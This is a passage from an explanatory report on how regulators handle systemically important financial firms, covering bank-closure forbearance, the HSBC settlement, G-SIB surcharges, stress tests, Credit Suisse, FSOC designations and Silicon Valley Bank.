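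Brown and Dinç also tried to find out why governments waited. A bank's borrowing from other banks did not help explain the delay, as it should have if officials feared that one failure would bring down the bank's lenders. Nor did whether the bank had a public credit rating, which they used to test whether officials feared that a closure would reveal bad news about other banks. The government's budget did matter. The effect was weaker in countries with a surplus or a small deficit, as one would expect if governments short of money were postponing the expense.

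However, the test for contagion is not very powerful, because banks often lend to one another overnight, while the data came from annual balance sheets that did not identify the lenders. Some lenders may have been state-owned banks lending to a weak bank on government orders.

Regulators may also go easier on weak banks because they judge each one against the industry average, an explanation that requires neither a fear of contagion nor a reluctance to pay. Kasa and Spiegel (1999) compare a rule under which regulators close any bank below a fixed level of health with one under which they close a bank only if it falls far enough below the average. Suppose the second rule sets the gap at four percentage points of capital. A bank with 4% capital would have to close when the average is 9%, but could stay open when the average is 6%. The second rule makes some sense as a way to judge managers,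 since a recession is more likely to be the cause when every bank is doing badly. A regulator who followed it would close fewer banks in bad times, much as Brown and Dinç observed.

*The Costs of Closing Failed Banks* (Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw, 2015) estimated a model in which US regulators dislike closing banks but know that delay may cost the insurance fund more. It attributed delays to a desire to defer costs, which corresponds to a low d, to political influence, and to an aversion to closing the largest and the smallest troubled banks. The aversion to closing the smallest banks can hardly reflect systemic importance.

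Those findings cover 1986 to 1992. *Study delves into regulators' decision-making in bank closures* (2015), a release from the University of Texas at Dallas, reports that the problems had disappeared by the 2008 to 2012 period. Wardlaw credited the regulators for examining their own mistakes after the earlier failures. The improvement also followed the 1991 law on prompt corrective action, so stricter rules may have helped. The improvement is weaker evidence about the largest banks, because the authorities propped up Citigroup in 2008 before anyone had to decide whether to close it.

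Politics can affect when a government takes over a failing bank, even where nobody asks for a favour. Brown and Dinç found fewer takeovers just before elections. Liu (2014) explains that local voters bear much of the cost of a bank failure and may blame the politicians in office.

Prompt closure is not the right policy everywhere. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* links forbearance to costlier crises but warns that hasty closures could cause an avoidable collapse. It recommends less discretion for supervisors in developing countries, partly because they have worse information. A new regulator of AI developers would also have poor information, because it would have no record of past failures from which to estimate p or L.

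### HSBC and "too big to jail"

Prosecutors face a related choice when a very large bank commits a crime. The best-known case involves HSBC, a London-based bank. The most detailed account of it is *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee that the full committee did not adopt.

In December 2012 HSBC admitted breaking US money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay about $1.92 billion. Its US subsidiary had failed to monitor more than $670 billion of wire transfers from HSBC Mexico, and drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through it. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the Justice Department filed charges but agreed not to pursue them if HSBC met certain conditions for five years. The bank did not plead guilty, and no executive or employee was prosecuted.

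Three months later, Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee that some financial institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". He said a criminal charge might harm the national economy or even the world's. In May 2013 he told a House committee that people had misconstrued this remark. He said that banks were "not too big to jail" and that the department would bring any case it could prove, although it had to consider the effect on innocent people. Another senior official testified that such side effects were never the deciding factor.

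The committee's staff disagreed, citing internal Treasury emails. In early September 2012 the Justice Department's money-laundering section recommended that HSBC plead guilty. On 10 September George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to Bernanke, warning that prosecuting such a bank could spread financial panic and suggesting that US penalties treated British banks unfairly. The next day British regulators told the US agencies that even a threat to HSBC's American charter could cause a global financial disaster. Their concern had some basis, since a guilty plea would have required the Comptroller of the Currency to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the charter. In November the Justice Department offered HSBC the deferred prosecution agreement.

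The staff concluded that Holder and other leaders had overruled the section because they feared the financial consequences. The sequence of events makes this plausible, but the emails record only what Treasury officials heard from the Justice Department, which did not hand over its own records of the decision. The staff also did not compare HSBC with a small bank that had committed the same offences, which might also have avoided a guilty plea.

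Loretta Lynch, then the federal prosecutor in Brooklyn, called the penalty in the HSBC settlement the largest in any prosecution under the main money-laundering law and said it showed that companies of any size must answer for their actions. HSBC also had to reform its controls and could face trial if it broke the agreement. Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department* nevertheless judged that the settlement did not seriously hurt the bank. An analyst cited by Rolling Stone put the penalty at about five weeks of HSBC's income, and The Economist noted that the bank's share price rose on the day of the announcement.

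HSBC also won changes to an offer that the department had presented as final. In the first draft, executives with failing compliance scores would lose their whole bonus for the year. In the final version, only senior executives faced this penalty, and it was no longer automatic.

A fine appeals to a prosecutor in this position because it punishes the bank without threatening to close it. HSBC's importance may therefore have changed the form of its punishment more than the amount. Poor preparation also added to the danger of a guilty plea. The British regulators wanted every agency to have a contingency plan before any prosecution, though they did not argue outright against one. Such plans, and an early decision on the charter, would have made a conviction less risky.

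Osborne's letter shows why leniency, good judgment and lobbying are hard to tell apart. He was lobbying for British banks, but his warning about contagion may also have been correct. The settlement would have looked the same whether the Justice Department accepted the warning on its merits or gave way to pressure. The statistical studies have a similar problem. Brown and Dinç could see which banks stayed open but not how much harm officials expected a closure to do. Kang and colleagues could estimate how much regulators disliked closing a bank, but that estimate combines harm to society with harm to the regulators themselves.

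A forecast of the damage, made before the decision, would help distinguish these motives. The Justice Department asked the Treasury for one in the HSBC case, but the Treasury replied that it could not offer a meaningful assessment.

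## How systemic banks came to carry extra duties after 2008

Supervisors hesitate to close a large bank because of the damage the closure would do. After 2008, governments tried to make large-bank failures rarer and less damaging. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks and supervisors agree on minimum standards for banks, wrote capital rules to make failure less likely. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) led the work on limiting the harm when a bank fails anyway.

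Moral hazard was one reason for the new rules. Another, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, was that a large bank's failure can harm many countries at once, so governments need a common minimum standard.

### How a bank gets its score

Every November the FSB publishes the list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). The list is based on data from the world's 75 largest banks, plus any others that were on the previous list or that national supervisors add. Each bank reports 13 figures to its supervisor. The Basel Committee turns them into a score, and the FSB and national authorities make the final decision.

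The score is an average of market shares. If a bank has €2 trillion of the sample's €80 trillion in total exposures, its share is 2.5%, or 250 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The Basel Committee does the same for the other figures, averages the shares within five categories, and then averages the five categories, so each counts for 20%. The table shows the result for a hypothetical bank from an earlier edition of the standard.

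| Category | What the figures measure | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms; securities issued | 208 |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting and, since 2021, trading volume | 837, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale | 392 |
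| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | 63 |

The average is 283. The committee capped substitutability at 500 because banks that dominate payments or custody were scoring higher than it had intended. Without the cap, this bank's score would be 350.

A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, and its surcharge depends on its band. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* gives the bands below. *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese business news report from 第一财经, gives the membership of the 25 November 2026 list, which has 29 banks.

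| Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | Seven, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

The percentages apply to risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets such as government bonds count for little and risky loans count in full. A bank with $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 350 falls in the 2.0% band, so it needs $30 billion more capital than it would without the surcharge. The cap on substitutability lowers its score to 283, which reduces the extra capital to $22.5 billion.

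The bank has to meet the surcharge with common equity, which is money it raises from shareholders or retains from profits instead of borrowing. It can lend the $30 billion out as usual.

The score measures how much harm a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail, so a cautious bank and a reckless one with the same 13 figures get the same surcharge. Supervisors may argue for an adjustment in exceptional cases, and the committee seems to have expected them to favour their own banks. A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower a bank's requirement than to raise it, while foreign authorities need a stronger justification to raise it.

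A bank that falls short of the surcharge must agree on a plan with its supervisor to rebuild its capital, and its dividends are limited until the capital is restored. This is much milder than closure and easier to impose, since stopping a dividend does not cut off anybody's deposits, although investors may take it as a sign of trouble.

### The incentive to shrink

The committee intended the rising charge to discourage banks from becoming more systemic. If a bank ever enters the top band, the committee will add another band above it with a surcharge one percentage point higher, so that further growth could still raise the bank's surcharge.

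Suppose the bank with $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets has a score of 335. Selling enough derivatives to lower the score to 325 would reduce its required capital by about $7.5 billion. If equity costs the bank six percentage points a year more than debt, it would save $450 million a year. A bank with a score of 420 would have to cut its score by more than 90 points for the same drop in its surcharge rate, so it has much less reason to try.

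The timing of surcharge changes also favours banks that shrink. A lower surcharge normally applies at once, whereas a higher one takes effect in January, fourteen months after the list comes out, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). Walker (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* that, on the 2026 list, BNP Paribas's surcharge rises to 2% and that of MUFG, a Japanese bank, falls to 1%.

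However, the incentive has two flaws. Some of the figures are year-end snapshots, so a bank can trim its balance sheet in December and expand again in January. The score is also based on shares of a total, so it does not rise if all the large banks grow together.

### The American version

US rules deal with the second flaw by making each large bank calculate two scores, as the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) describes. The first closely follows the Basel method. The second replaces substitutability with the bank's reliance on short-term wholesale funding, the kind of borrowing that dried up in 2007 and 2008. It also multiplies the bank's figures by fixed numbers instead of dividing them by a global total, so a bank that doubles in size gets a higher score even if its rivals double too. Each score produces a surcharge, and the larger one applies.

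The second method is usually stricter. It adds half a percentage point for every 100 points of score, with no ceiling at 2.5% or jump to 3.5%. If the bank in the example scored 350 on the first method and 650 on the second, its surcharge would be 3.5%, and it would need $52.5 billion instead of $30 billion. In December 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) found that six American banks faced higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method.

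Under fixed multipliers, inflation and economic growth raise a bank's score even when the bank is no more important than before. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the combined second-method scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18%, while their first-method scores fell by 3%. The Federal Reserve attributes some of this divergence to measurement error. In March 2026 it proposed to adjust the multipliers, average more of the figures over the year and narrow the bands. According to Jones Day's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* (2026), the proposal would lower the average surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%. As of 1 December, the Federal Reserve was preparing to adopt the final version, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

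The surcharge has not made the American G-SIBs smaller as a group. Their assets grew faster after 2020 than in the previous decade. But pandemic policies greatly increased bank deposits in those years, and the banks might have grown even more without the surcharge.

### Enhanced standards and stress tests

The surcharge is one of several duties based on section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law of 2010. Section 165 directs the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for large bank holding companies than for other firms, and to make them stricter still as size and risk increase. The standards cover capital, liquidity, risk management and planning for failure. Congress originally applied section 165 to companies with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve extend the standards to some companies above $100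 billion.

Since 2019 the Federal Reserve has sorted these companies into four categories. The first contains G-SIBs, and the second contains other companies with at least $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity. Companies with $100 billion or more in assets file a quarterly report on their structure, activities and funding, which helps to determine their category. Silicon Valley Bank was in the fourth and most lightly regulated category when it failed, so it did not have to meet the full requirement to hold enough liquid assets to survive a 30-day run.

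Stress tests estimate how a bank would fare in a hypothetical crisis. The bank submits detailed data on its loans, securities and income. The Federal Reserve devises a severe recession scenario, in which unemployment might reach 10% and property prices collapse, and uses its own models to estimate the bank's losses. Since 2020 the result has helped determine a capital requirement called the stress capital buffer. In the Federal Reserve's original design, the buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the hypothetical recession plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%.

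If the example bank's capital ratio fell from 12% to 9.2% and its planned dividends came to 0.4% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer would be 3.2%. With the basic minimum of 4.5% and, say, a 2% surcharge, the total would be 9.7%, or $145.5 billion. If the bank's capital dropped below that total, restrictions on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses would begin automatically and tighten as its capital fell further.

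In earlier years the Federal Reserve could also reject a bank's capital plan because of weaknesses in how the bank prepared it. It did this to Citigroup in 2014, which stopped the bank from raising its dividend even though its capital stayed above the minimum in the stress test. The automatic system leaves less room for that kind of judgment. It also limits forbearance, because the restrictions do not depend on an official deciding to act.

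Banks have long complained that they cannot predict their stress test results. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to invite public comment each year on its models and scenarios and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

### Debt that can absorb losses

Extra capital makes failure less likely, but a large enough loss will still exhaust it. The FSB therefore requires G-SIBs to have a second layer of funding that can absorb losses, mostly long-term bonds. Equity and eligible debt together must total at least 18% of risk-weighted assets, not counting the surcharge and other buffers. For the example bank, that is $270 billion.

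Most US plans for using this money rely on a large bank's parent company issuing the bonds while its subsidiaries hold the deposits and make the loans. Suppose the parent has $150 billion of equity and $120 billion of long-term bonds, and the group loses $180 billion. The authorities put only the parent into resolution. Its shareholders lose everything, and the bondholders absorb the remaining $30 billion of losses. The other $90 billion of the bondholders' claims becomes equity in a new parent. The subsidiaries open on Monday with their capital restored, and no depositor has lost money.

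National supervisors check that a bank has enough of this debt. In the United States, a bank that runs down the buffer on top of the requirement faces limits on dividends and bonuses. The arrangement depends on the bonds being held by investors who can bear the loss. If other banks owned most of the bonds, wiping out the debt would spread the trouble the authorities were trying to contain.

### Resolution plans

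A resolution plan, or living will, sets out how a bank could go through bankruptcy without a rescue. The largest American banks submit theirs to the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, normally every two years. Each bank must identify the services that have to continue, show where in the group the capital and cash would be, and explain how it would unwind its derivatives. For G-SIBs, supervisors from the main countries where a bank operates also meet in a crisis management group to review whether they could wind it down.

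If the two US agencies jointly decide that a plan is not credible, the bank gets a deadline to fix it. If the bank misses the deadline, they can impose tighter capital or liquidity rules or restrict its growth. After two more years they can order it to sell parts of its business. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight American G-SIBs, including JPMorgan and Bank of America. Wells Fargo did not fix all the faults in time, and that December the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank businesses. They lifted the restrictions the following April, after it revised its plan.

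Because the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must make the finding jointly, a bank can face a milder outcome than one of them wanted. In 2024 the FDIC judged the weaknesses in Citigroup's plan serious enough to be a deficiency, the finding that starts this process. The Federal Reserve did not agree, so Citigroup received only the lesser finding of a shortcoming.

### Examiners who stay at the bank

Teams of examiners also work with the largest banks all year. The Federal Reserve coordinates its supervision of the most systemic firms through a national programme, so that no single reserve bank judges a firm alone. Banks provide internal risk reports, board papers and data on request. Examiners rate a bank's capital, liquidity and governance. A poor rating can prevent a bank from making acquisitions or starting new activities, and more serious failings can lead to a public enforcement order.

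In 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it fixed its governance. The cap lasted until June 2025. The case shows that a regulator can punish a very large bank for years without endangering it, if the penalty limits the bank's growth and leaves its existing business alone.

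Examiners who work in a bank's offices can come to see things as the bank does. The New York Fed already had resident teams before 2008. In 2009 David Beim, a Columbia University professor, led an internal review of what had gone wrong, and the people he interviewed described a culture of deference in which examiners were reluctant to challenge the banks they supervised.

### Whether closer supervision works

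Supervisors spend more time on banks that are large or look risky, which makes it hard to tell whether their attention makes banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) addresses this problem by using differences between the Federal Reserve's twelve districts. Records of supervisors' working hours show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after accounting for their size, complexity and risk. A bank that ranks near the top in a district of small banks would rank lower in a district of large ones, so similar banks can get different amounts of attention.

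One study matched the largest banks in their districts, which received more supervision, with similar banks in districts that had bigger ones. The banks with more supervision had less risky loans and more stable earnings, and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less.

This is good evidence that supervision matters apart from written rules, since both groups of banks were under the same rules. It also suggests that supervisors pay more attention to banks that are important relative to their neighbours. The findings apply less clearly to JPMorgan, which would be near the top of any district and so has no lower-ranked bank of similar size to compare it with. The study also doesn't examine whether a bank's political weight affects what supervisors do with the problems they find.

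### Whether investors still expect rescues

Bondholders who expect a rescue accept lower interest, so the gap between large and small banks' borrowing costs roughly measures how much large banks benefit from that expectation. Economists have to adjust for other reasons a large bank might borrow cheaply, such as safer assets or bonds that are easier to sell, and their estimates depend heavily on how they do this.

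In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2014, the International Monetary Fund estimated that expectations of a government rescue lowered borrowing costs for systemically important banks by up to $70 billion a year in the United States and up to $300 billion a year in the euro area in 2011 and 2012. This advantage had shrunk from its peak during the crisis.

GAO reached a more optimistic conclusion about American banks a few months later, in *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014). It ran 42 statistical models of bond costs for each year from 2006 to 2013. Large banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones in every model for 2008 and 2009, but paid more in over half of the models for 2011 to 2013. When GAO assumed 2008 levels of credit risk for those later years, however, large banks again had an advantage in most models. Investors place little value on a possible rescue when they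 see no prospect of failure, so a small advantage in calm years does not prove that they have stopped expecting rescues.

In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) compared the price of insurance against a bank's default with an estimate of how close the bank was to insolvency. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, investors charged much more to insure the debt of an American G-SIB than they had before for one equally close to insolvency. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu inferred that investors thought a bailout had become much less likely.

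This is the most persuasive of the three estimates because it compares banks in similar danger. It still depends on the model measuring closeness to insolvency equally well in both periods, and investors learned in 2008 that banks' financial statements can hide a great deal. The result concerns wholesale creditors, so the rescue of depositors in March 2023 does not contradict it.

In *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-to-Fail Reforms* (2021), the FSB found that systemically important banks had much more capital and were easier to wind down, that their funding advantage had fallen from its crisis peak, and that the reforms had not noticeably reduced the supply of credit. It judged that the reforms' benefits to society exceeded their costs, but found that obstacles to winding down a large bank remained and that governments were still supporting smaller failing banks. The FSB was assessing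 its own policy, and no G-SIB had yet failed.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, the second-largest Swiss bank, nearly failed in March 2023. It had been a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) since the first list in 2011, and it had loss-absorbing bonds and a resolution plan. After years of scandals and losses at the bank, customers moved about 110 billion Swiss francs out of it in the last quarter of 2022. Its capital ratio at the end of that year was 14.1%, well above the requirement. The withdrawals accelerated in March after several American banks failed and Credit Suisse's largest shareholder said it would not invest more. They continued despite a 50 billion franc loan from the Swiss central bank.

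On 19 March 2023 the Swiss government announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The government used emergency powers to let the deal proceed without a vote by either bank's shareholders. It also arranged up to 200 billion francs of further central bank loans, guaranteed half of that amount, and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds.

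The authorities had a plan for winding down Credit Suisse, a G-SIB, but did not use it. Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, said that following the plan would probably have triggered an international financial crisis. Her defenders can point out that the merger with UBS kept the bank's services running and limited contagion. UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August 2023 without using it, and taxpayers made money from the fees. Investors also bore large losses, which Citigroup's investors mostly avoided in 2008.

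The FSB defended the regime on different grounds. Its review, *2023 Bank Failures*, concluded that the authorities could have carried out the resolution plan and that having a workable alternative helped them. The FSB recommended improvements, including better access to emergency cash and more work on the legal difficulties of writing off bonds sold to investors abroad, but did not think the framework needed replacing.

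Critics find this unconvincing. If the plan was ready, officials' reluctance to use it shows that they still feared resolution more than a merger with public support. Keller-Sutter's explanation is a serious problem for the regime, because the plan was supposed to prevent the kind of damage she described. The merger also left Switzerland with one bank whose balance sheet is about twice the country's annual output. FINMA also reversed the usual order of losses, since shareholders received 3 billion francs while the bondholders got nothing. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the write-off had been unlawful, and FINMA appealed.

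A willing buyer will often look safer than an untested procedure, so the choice to merge Credit Suisse with UBS is weaker evidence against resolution plans than it first appears. If UBS itself failed, a merger would be much harder to arrange, because no other Swiss bank is big enough to buy it. The capital surcharge did not protect Credit Suisse from a run. Capital reassures people that a bank can absorb losses, but many of Credit Suisse's customers had stopped trusting its managers.

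Supervision of Credit Suisse had been lenient as well as intrusive. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that the bank's leaders were chiefly responsible for its collapse. It also criticised FINMA for giving the bank relief in 2017 from capital rules, which are among the most important extra duties of a G-SIB. Without that relief, the bank's weakness would have shown up earlier. In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed that UBS fully back its foreign subsidiaries with capital, which the government estimated would require about $26 billion more. UBS called the proposal extreme.

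## How firms leave the systemic class and how its rules are loosened

Credit Suisse won relief from some capital rules while it stayed on the G-SIB list. Authorities can also release a firm from the systemic class or loosen the rules for every firm in it. US officials have done both. They designated four large nonbank companies in 2013 and 2014, and all four had left the class by the end of 2018.

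### How FSOC designates a company

In 2008 the US government rescued AIG, an insurance group that the Federal Reserve did not supervise. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. Section 113 of the act lets FSOC "designate" a nonbank financial company, which places it under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards.

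FSOC may designate a company if its financial distress could threaten US financial stability, or if the size, nature or mix of its activities could do so even without distress. It must weigh ten considerations, including the company's debt, its links to other large financial firms and the regulation it already faces. The act does not define "threat to financial stability", so FSOC has had to interpret the term.

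A notice in the Federal Register (2026) sets out the procedure, most of which dates from 2019. In the first stage, FSOC reviews information that is public or held by other regulators, and gives the company at least 60 days' notice before voting on whether to proceed to the second. In the second stage, it collects confidential data from the company. A proposed designation then needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members (seven if all ten seats are filled), including the Treasury Secretary, who can therefore veto it. The company can contest the proposal at a private hearing, after which FSOC must approve it again by the same margin.

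A designated company can ask a federal district court to rescind the decision. FSOC must also review each designation at least once a year and withdraw it if the company no longer meets the test. These companies have far more to dispute than banks on the G-SIB list, because FSOC has to argue a case against each company, whereas a bank is listed mostly because of a score.

### Four companies and their exits

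| Company | Designated | Left the class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | It sold most of its business |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A court rescinded the designation |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC changed its assessment |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC changed its assessment |

GE Capital, the lending arm of the manufacturer General Electric, left the systemic class as the law's designers would have wanted, by shrinking and changing its business. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of GE Capital. By the time FSOC removed the designation, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half, greatly reduced its short-term borrowing and stopped lending to American consumers. Designation was probably not the only motive, because General Electric's shareholders had already learned from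 the 2008 crisis how dangerous a large finance business could be.

MetLife, the biggest US life insurer, sued FSOC. Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled in MetLife's favour on 30 March 2016 and called FSOC's process "fatally flawed", as Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife 'Fatally Flawed'* (2016) reported. Her objections in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016) concerned how FSOC had reached its decision. FSOC had promised in its guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. It also listed other firms' exposures to MetLife without properly estimating their losses. An agency may change its approach if it explains why, but FSOC insisted that it had not changed its approach.

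Collyer also faulted FSOC for deliberately ignoring what designation would cost MetLife. The act does not list cost as a consideration, but it lets FSOC consider any other risk-related factor it deems appropriate. Collyer applied the reasoning of *Michigan v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2015 that an environmental regulator told to act where "appropriate" had to consider cost. She also noted that heavy costs might weaken an insurer, so cost could be relevant to risk as well as fairness.

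FSOC reasonably replied to the objection about vulnerability that the act required it to consider what a company's distress could do, not how likely that distress was. The Basel score for banks leaves out likelihood for the same reason. The demand for a cost estimate was also awkward, since the Federal Reserve writes a company's standards only after FSOC has designated it. The Obama administration appealed, but MetLife and the Trump administration agreed to end the case in January 2018, so no higher court settled these questions.

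AIG's release is harder to classify. The company had shrunk from about $1 trillion in assets in 2007 to about $500 billion, but mostly before FSOC designated it. FSOC cited AIG's later cuts in debt and derivatives, along with a new analysis of how its failure would affect others. The vote was six to three, and Janet Yellen, whom President Obama had appointed to chair the Federal Reserve, voted for release, so party loyalty cannot fully explain the result.

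Prudential, another insurer, had grown from roughly $700 billion in assets to more than $800 billion by the time FSOC released it. FSOC said it saw less danger after further analysis than it had before. Jeremy Kress, a law professor at the University of Michigan, objected at the time that the company had become more systemic since 2013. Better analysis can justify such a reversal, but new officials can also make one because they want to, and outsiders would see the same outcome in either case.

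### Guidance that changes with the administration

In December 2019 FSOC adopted guidance that made further designations unlikely. It would first try an "activities-based approach", which means asking existing regulators to deal with a risky product or practice at every firm that uses it. It would consider designating a single company only if this failed, and would then weigh the costs and benefits and assess how likely the company was to get into distress.

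The activities-based approach has a sensible rationale. If only one insurer has to hold extra capital against a risky product, customers can buy it from rivals, and the risk moves to those firms without shrinking. But FSOC can only recommend action to other regulators, and they may lack the power or the will to act.

The likelihood test is harder to apply. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $1 trillion, designation would halve the chance of failure, and the extra regulation would cost $1 billion a year. If the company has a 1% chance of failing each year, designation saves an average of $5 billion a year and is clearly worthwhile. If the chance is 0.1%, it saves only $0.5 billion, and FSOC should not designate the company. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for a company that has never failed. AIG still had a high credit rating days before its rescue.

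FSOC removed all three hurdles in November 2023, under the Biden administration. The 30 March 2026 proposal would bring them back. It would also define a threat more narrowly, changing the test from events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy to an impairment that could inflict "severe damage" on the economy. A company or its regulators would generally get 180 days to fix a problem before the process continued, though FSOC could still act faster in an emergency.

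The same proposal would have FSOC consider whether financial regulation is a risk to stability, because undue burdens could slow economic growth. FSOC concedes in its economic analysis that the new steps may delay action against a threat that designation would handle better. Three advocacy groups opposed the change in a joint letter, Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, arguing that it would make risky firms harder to designate. FSOC does soften the likelihood test by stating that it would not have to find distress reasonably likely.

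The proposal was not yet final in the autumn of 2026. According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the 15 July meeting, FSOC was still working to finalise it. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the next meeting on 29 September, lists votes on a budget and minutes but none on the guidance.

These swings in written policy have had little effect on which firms are in the class. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* noted that FSOC has designated no firm in over a decade. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a council of federal inspectors general, covered December 2019 to July 2024. FSOC's designations committee was supposed to meet every quarter but never met in that time, because FSOC had not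 selected any company. Other committees monitored risks, and the inspectors found no failure to carry out the law. Still, FSOC made no designations in the eight months of the audit period when the easier rules were in force.

### The higher thresholds and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018, Congress raised the threshold for enhanced bank standards from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The bill passed the Senate by 67 votes to 31, with 17 votes from the Democratic side. Its supporters argued that a regional bank with $60 billion in assets was far less dangerous than JPMorgan and should not bear similar compliance costs. The Federal Reserve could have kept strict standards for banks just below the new threshold, but in October 2019 it relaxed many of them. One governor, Lael Brainard, dissented, warning that the change weakened core safeguards.

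Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) already had more than $50 billion in assets at the end of 2017, so under the old threshold it would have faced enhanced standards years before it failed. Under the new rules it entered the lightest category for large banks in 2021, and the Federal Reserve would not have included it in a stress test until 2024. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the failure. The review, published in April 2023, estimated that under the earlier liquidity rule SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023.

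The review also found many problems that supervisors could have dealt with under the existing rules. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They planned to downgrade its rating for that risk, and they had spent months preparing an agreement requiring the bank to fix other faults. SVB collapsed before they completed either.

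Defenders of the 2018 and 2019 changes therefore argue that supervisors failed to use their powers, and that tougher rules would have made little difference. The size of the run supports the second claim. SVB's customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and were expected to take another $100 billion the next day, far more than the old liquidity rule assumed a bank would lose in a month. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test also would not have tested SVB for the rise in interest rates that hurt it, because the test assumed rates would fall.

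Barr argued that the looser rules and the timid supervision had a common cause. Staff told his team that from about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that the review was done by a single board member and called for an independent review. Her caution was fair, because Barr favoured stricter regulation and was judging his predecessor's policy. But the unused powers are only weak evidence against his argument, because officials told to avoid burdening banks will use their powers less. The shortfall in liquid assets is evidence that the old rules would have forced SVB to confront its problems earlier, but it is weaker evidence that they would have saved the bank from the run.

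The authorities treated SVB as systemic only once it had failed, when they guaranteed all its deposits.

### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

After Bowman became vice chair for supervision in June 2025, the Federal Reserve began to reduce several of the extra duties of large banks. In November 2025 it joined the FDIC and the Comptroller of the Currency in loosening the enhanced leverage ratio requirement, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures without adjusting for risk. The parent company of a G-SIB used to need 5% and now needs 3% plus half its surcharge under the Basel method. With a 2% surcharge it needs 4%, so on $3 trillion of exposures the requirement falls from $150 billion to $120 billion.

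The actual reduction for parent companies is much smaller, about $13 billion for all the G-SIBs together by the agencies' estimate, because other capital rules still require most of that money. Requirements at their subsidiary banks fell by more than $200 billion, though the groups cannot pay most of this out to shareholders. The agencies mainly argued that the old ratio discouraged banks from holding and trading US government bonds, which carry little credit risk. SVB's losses on long-term government-backed bonds show that such assets can still be risky.

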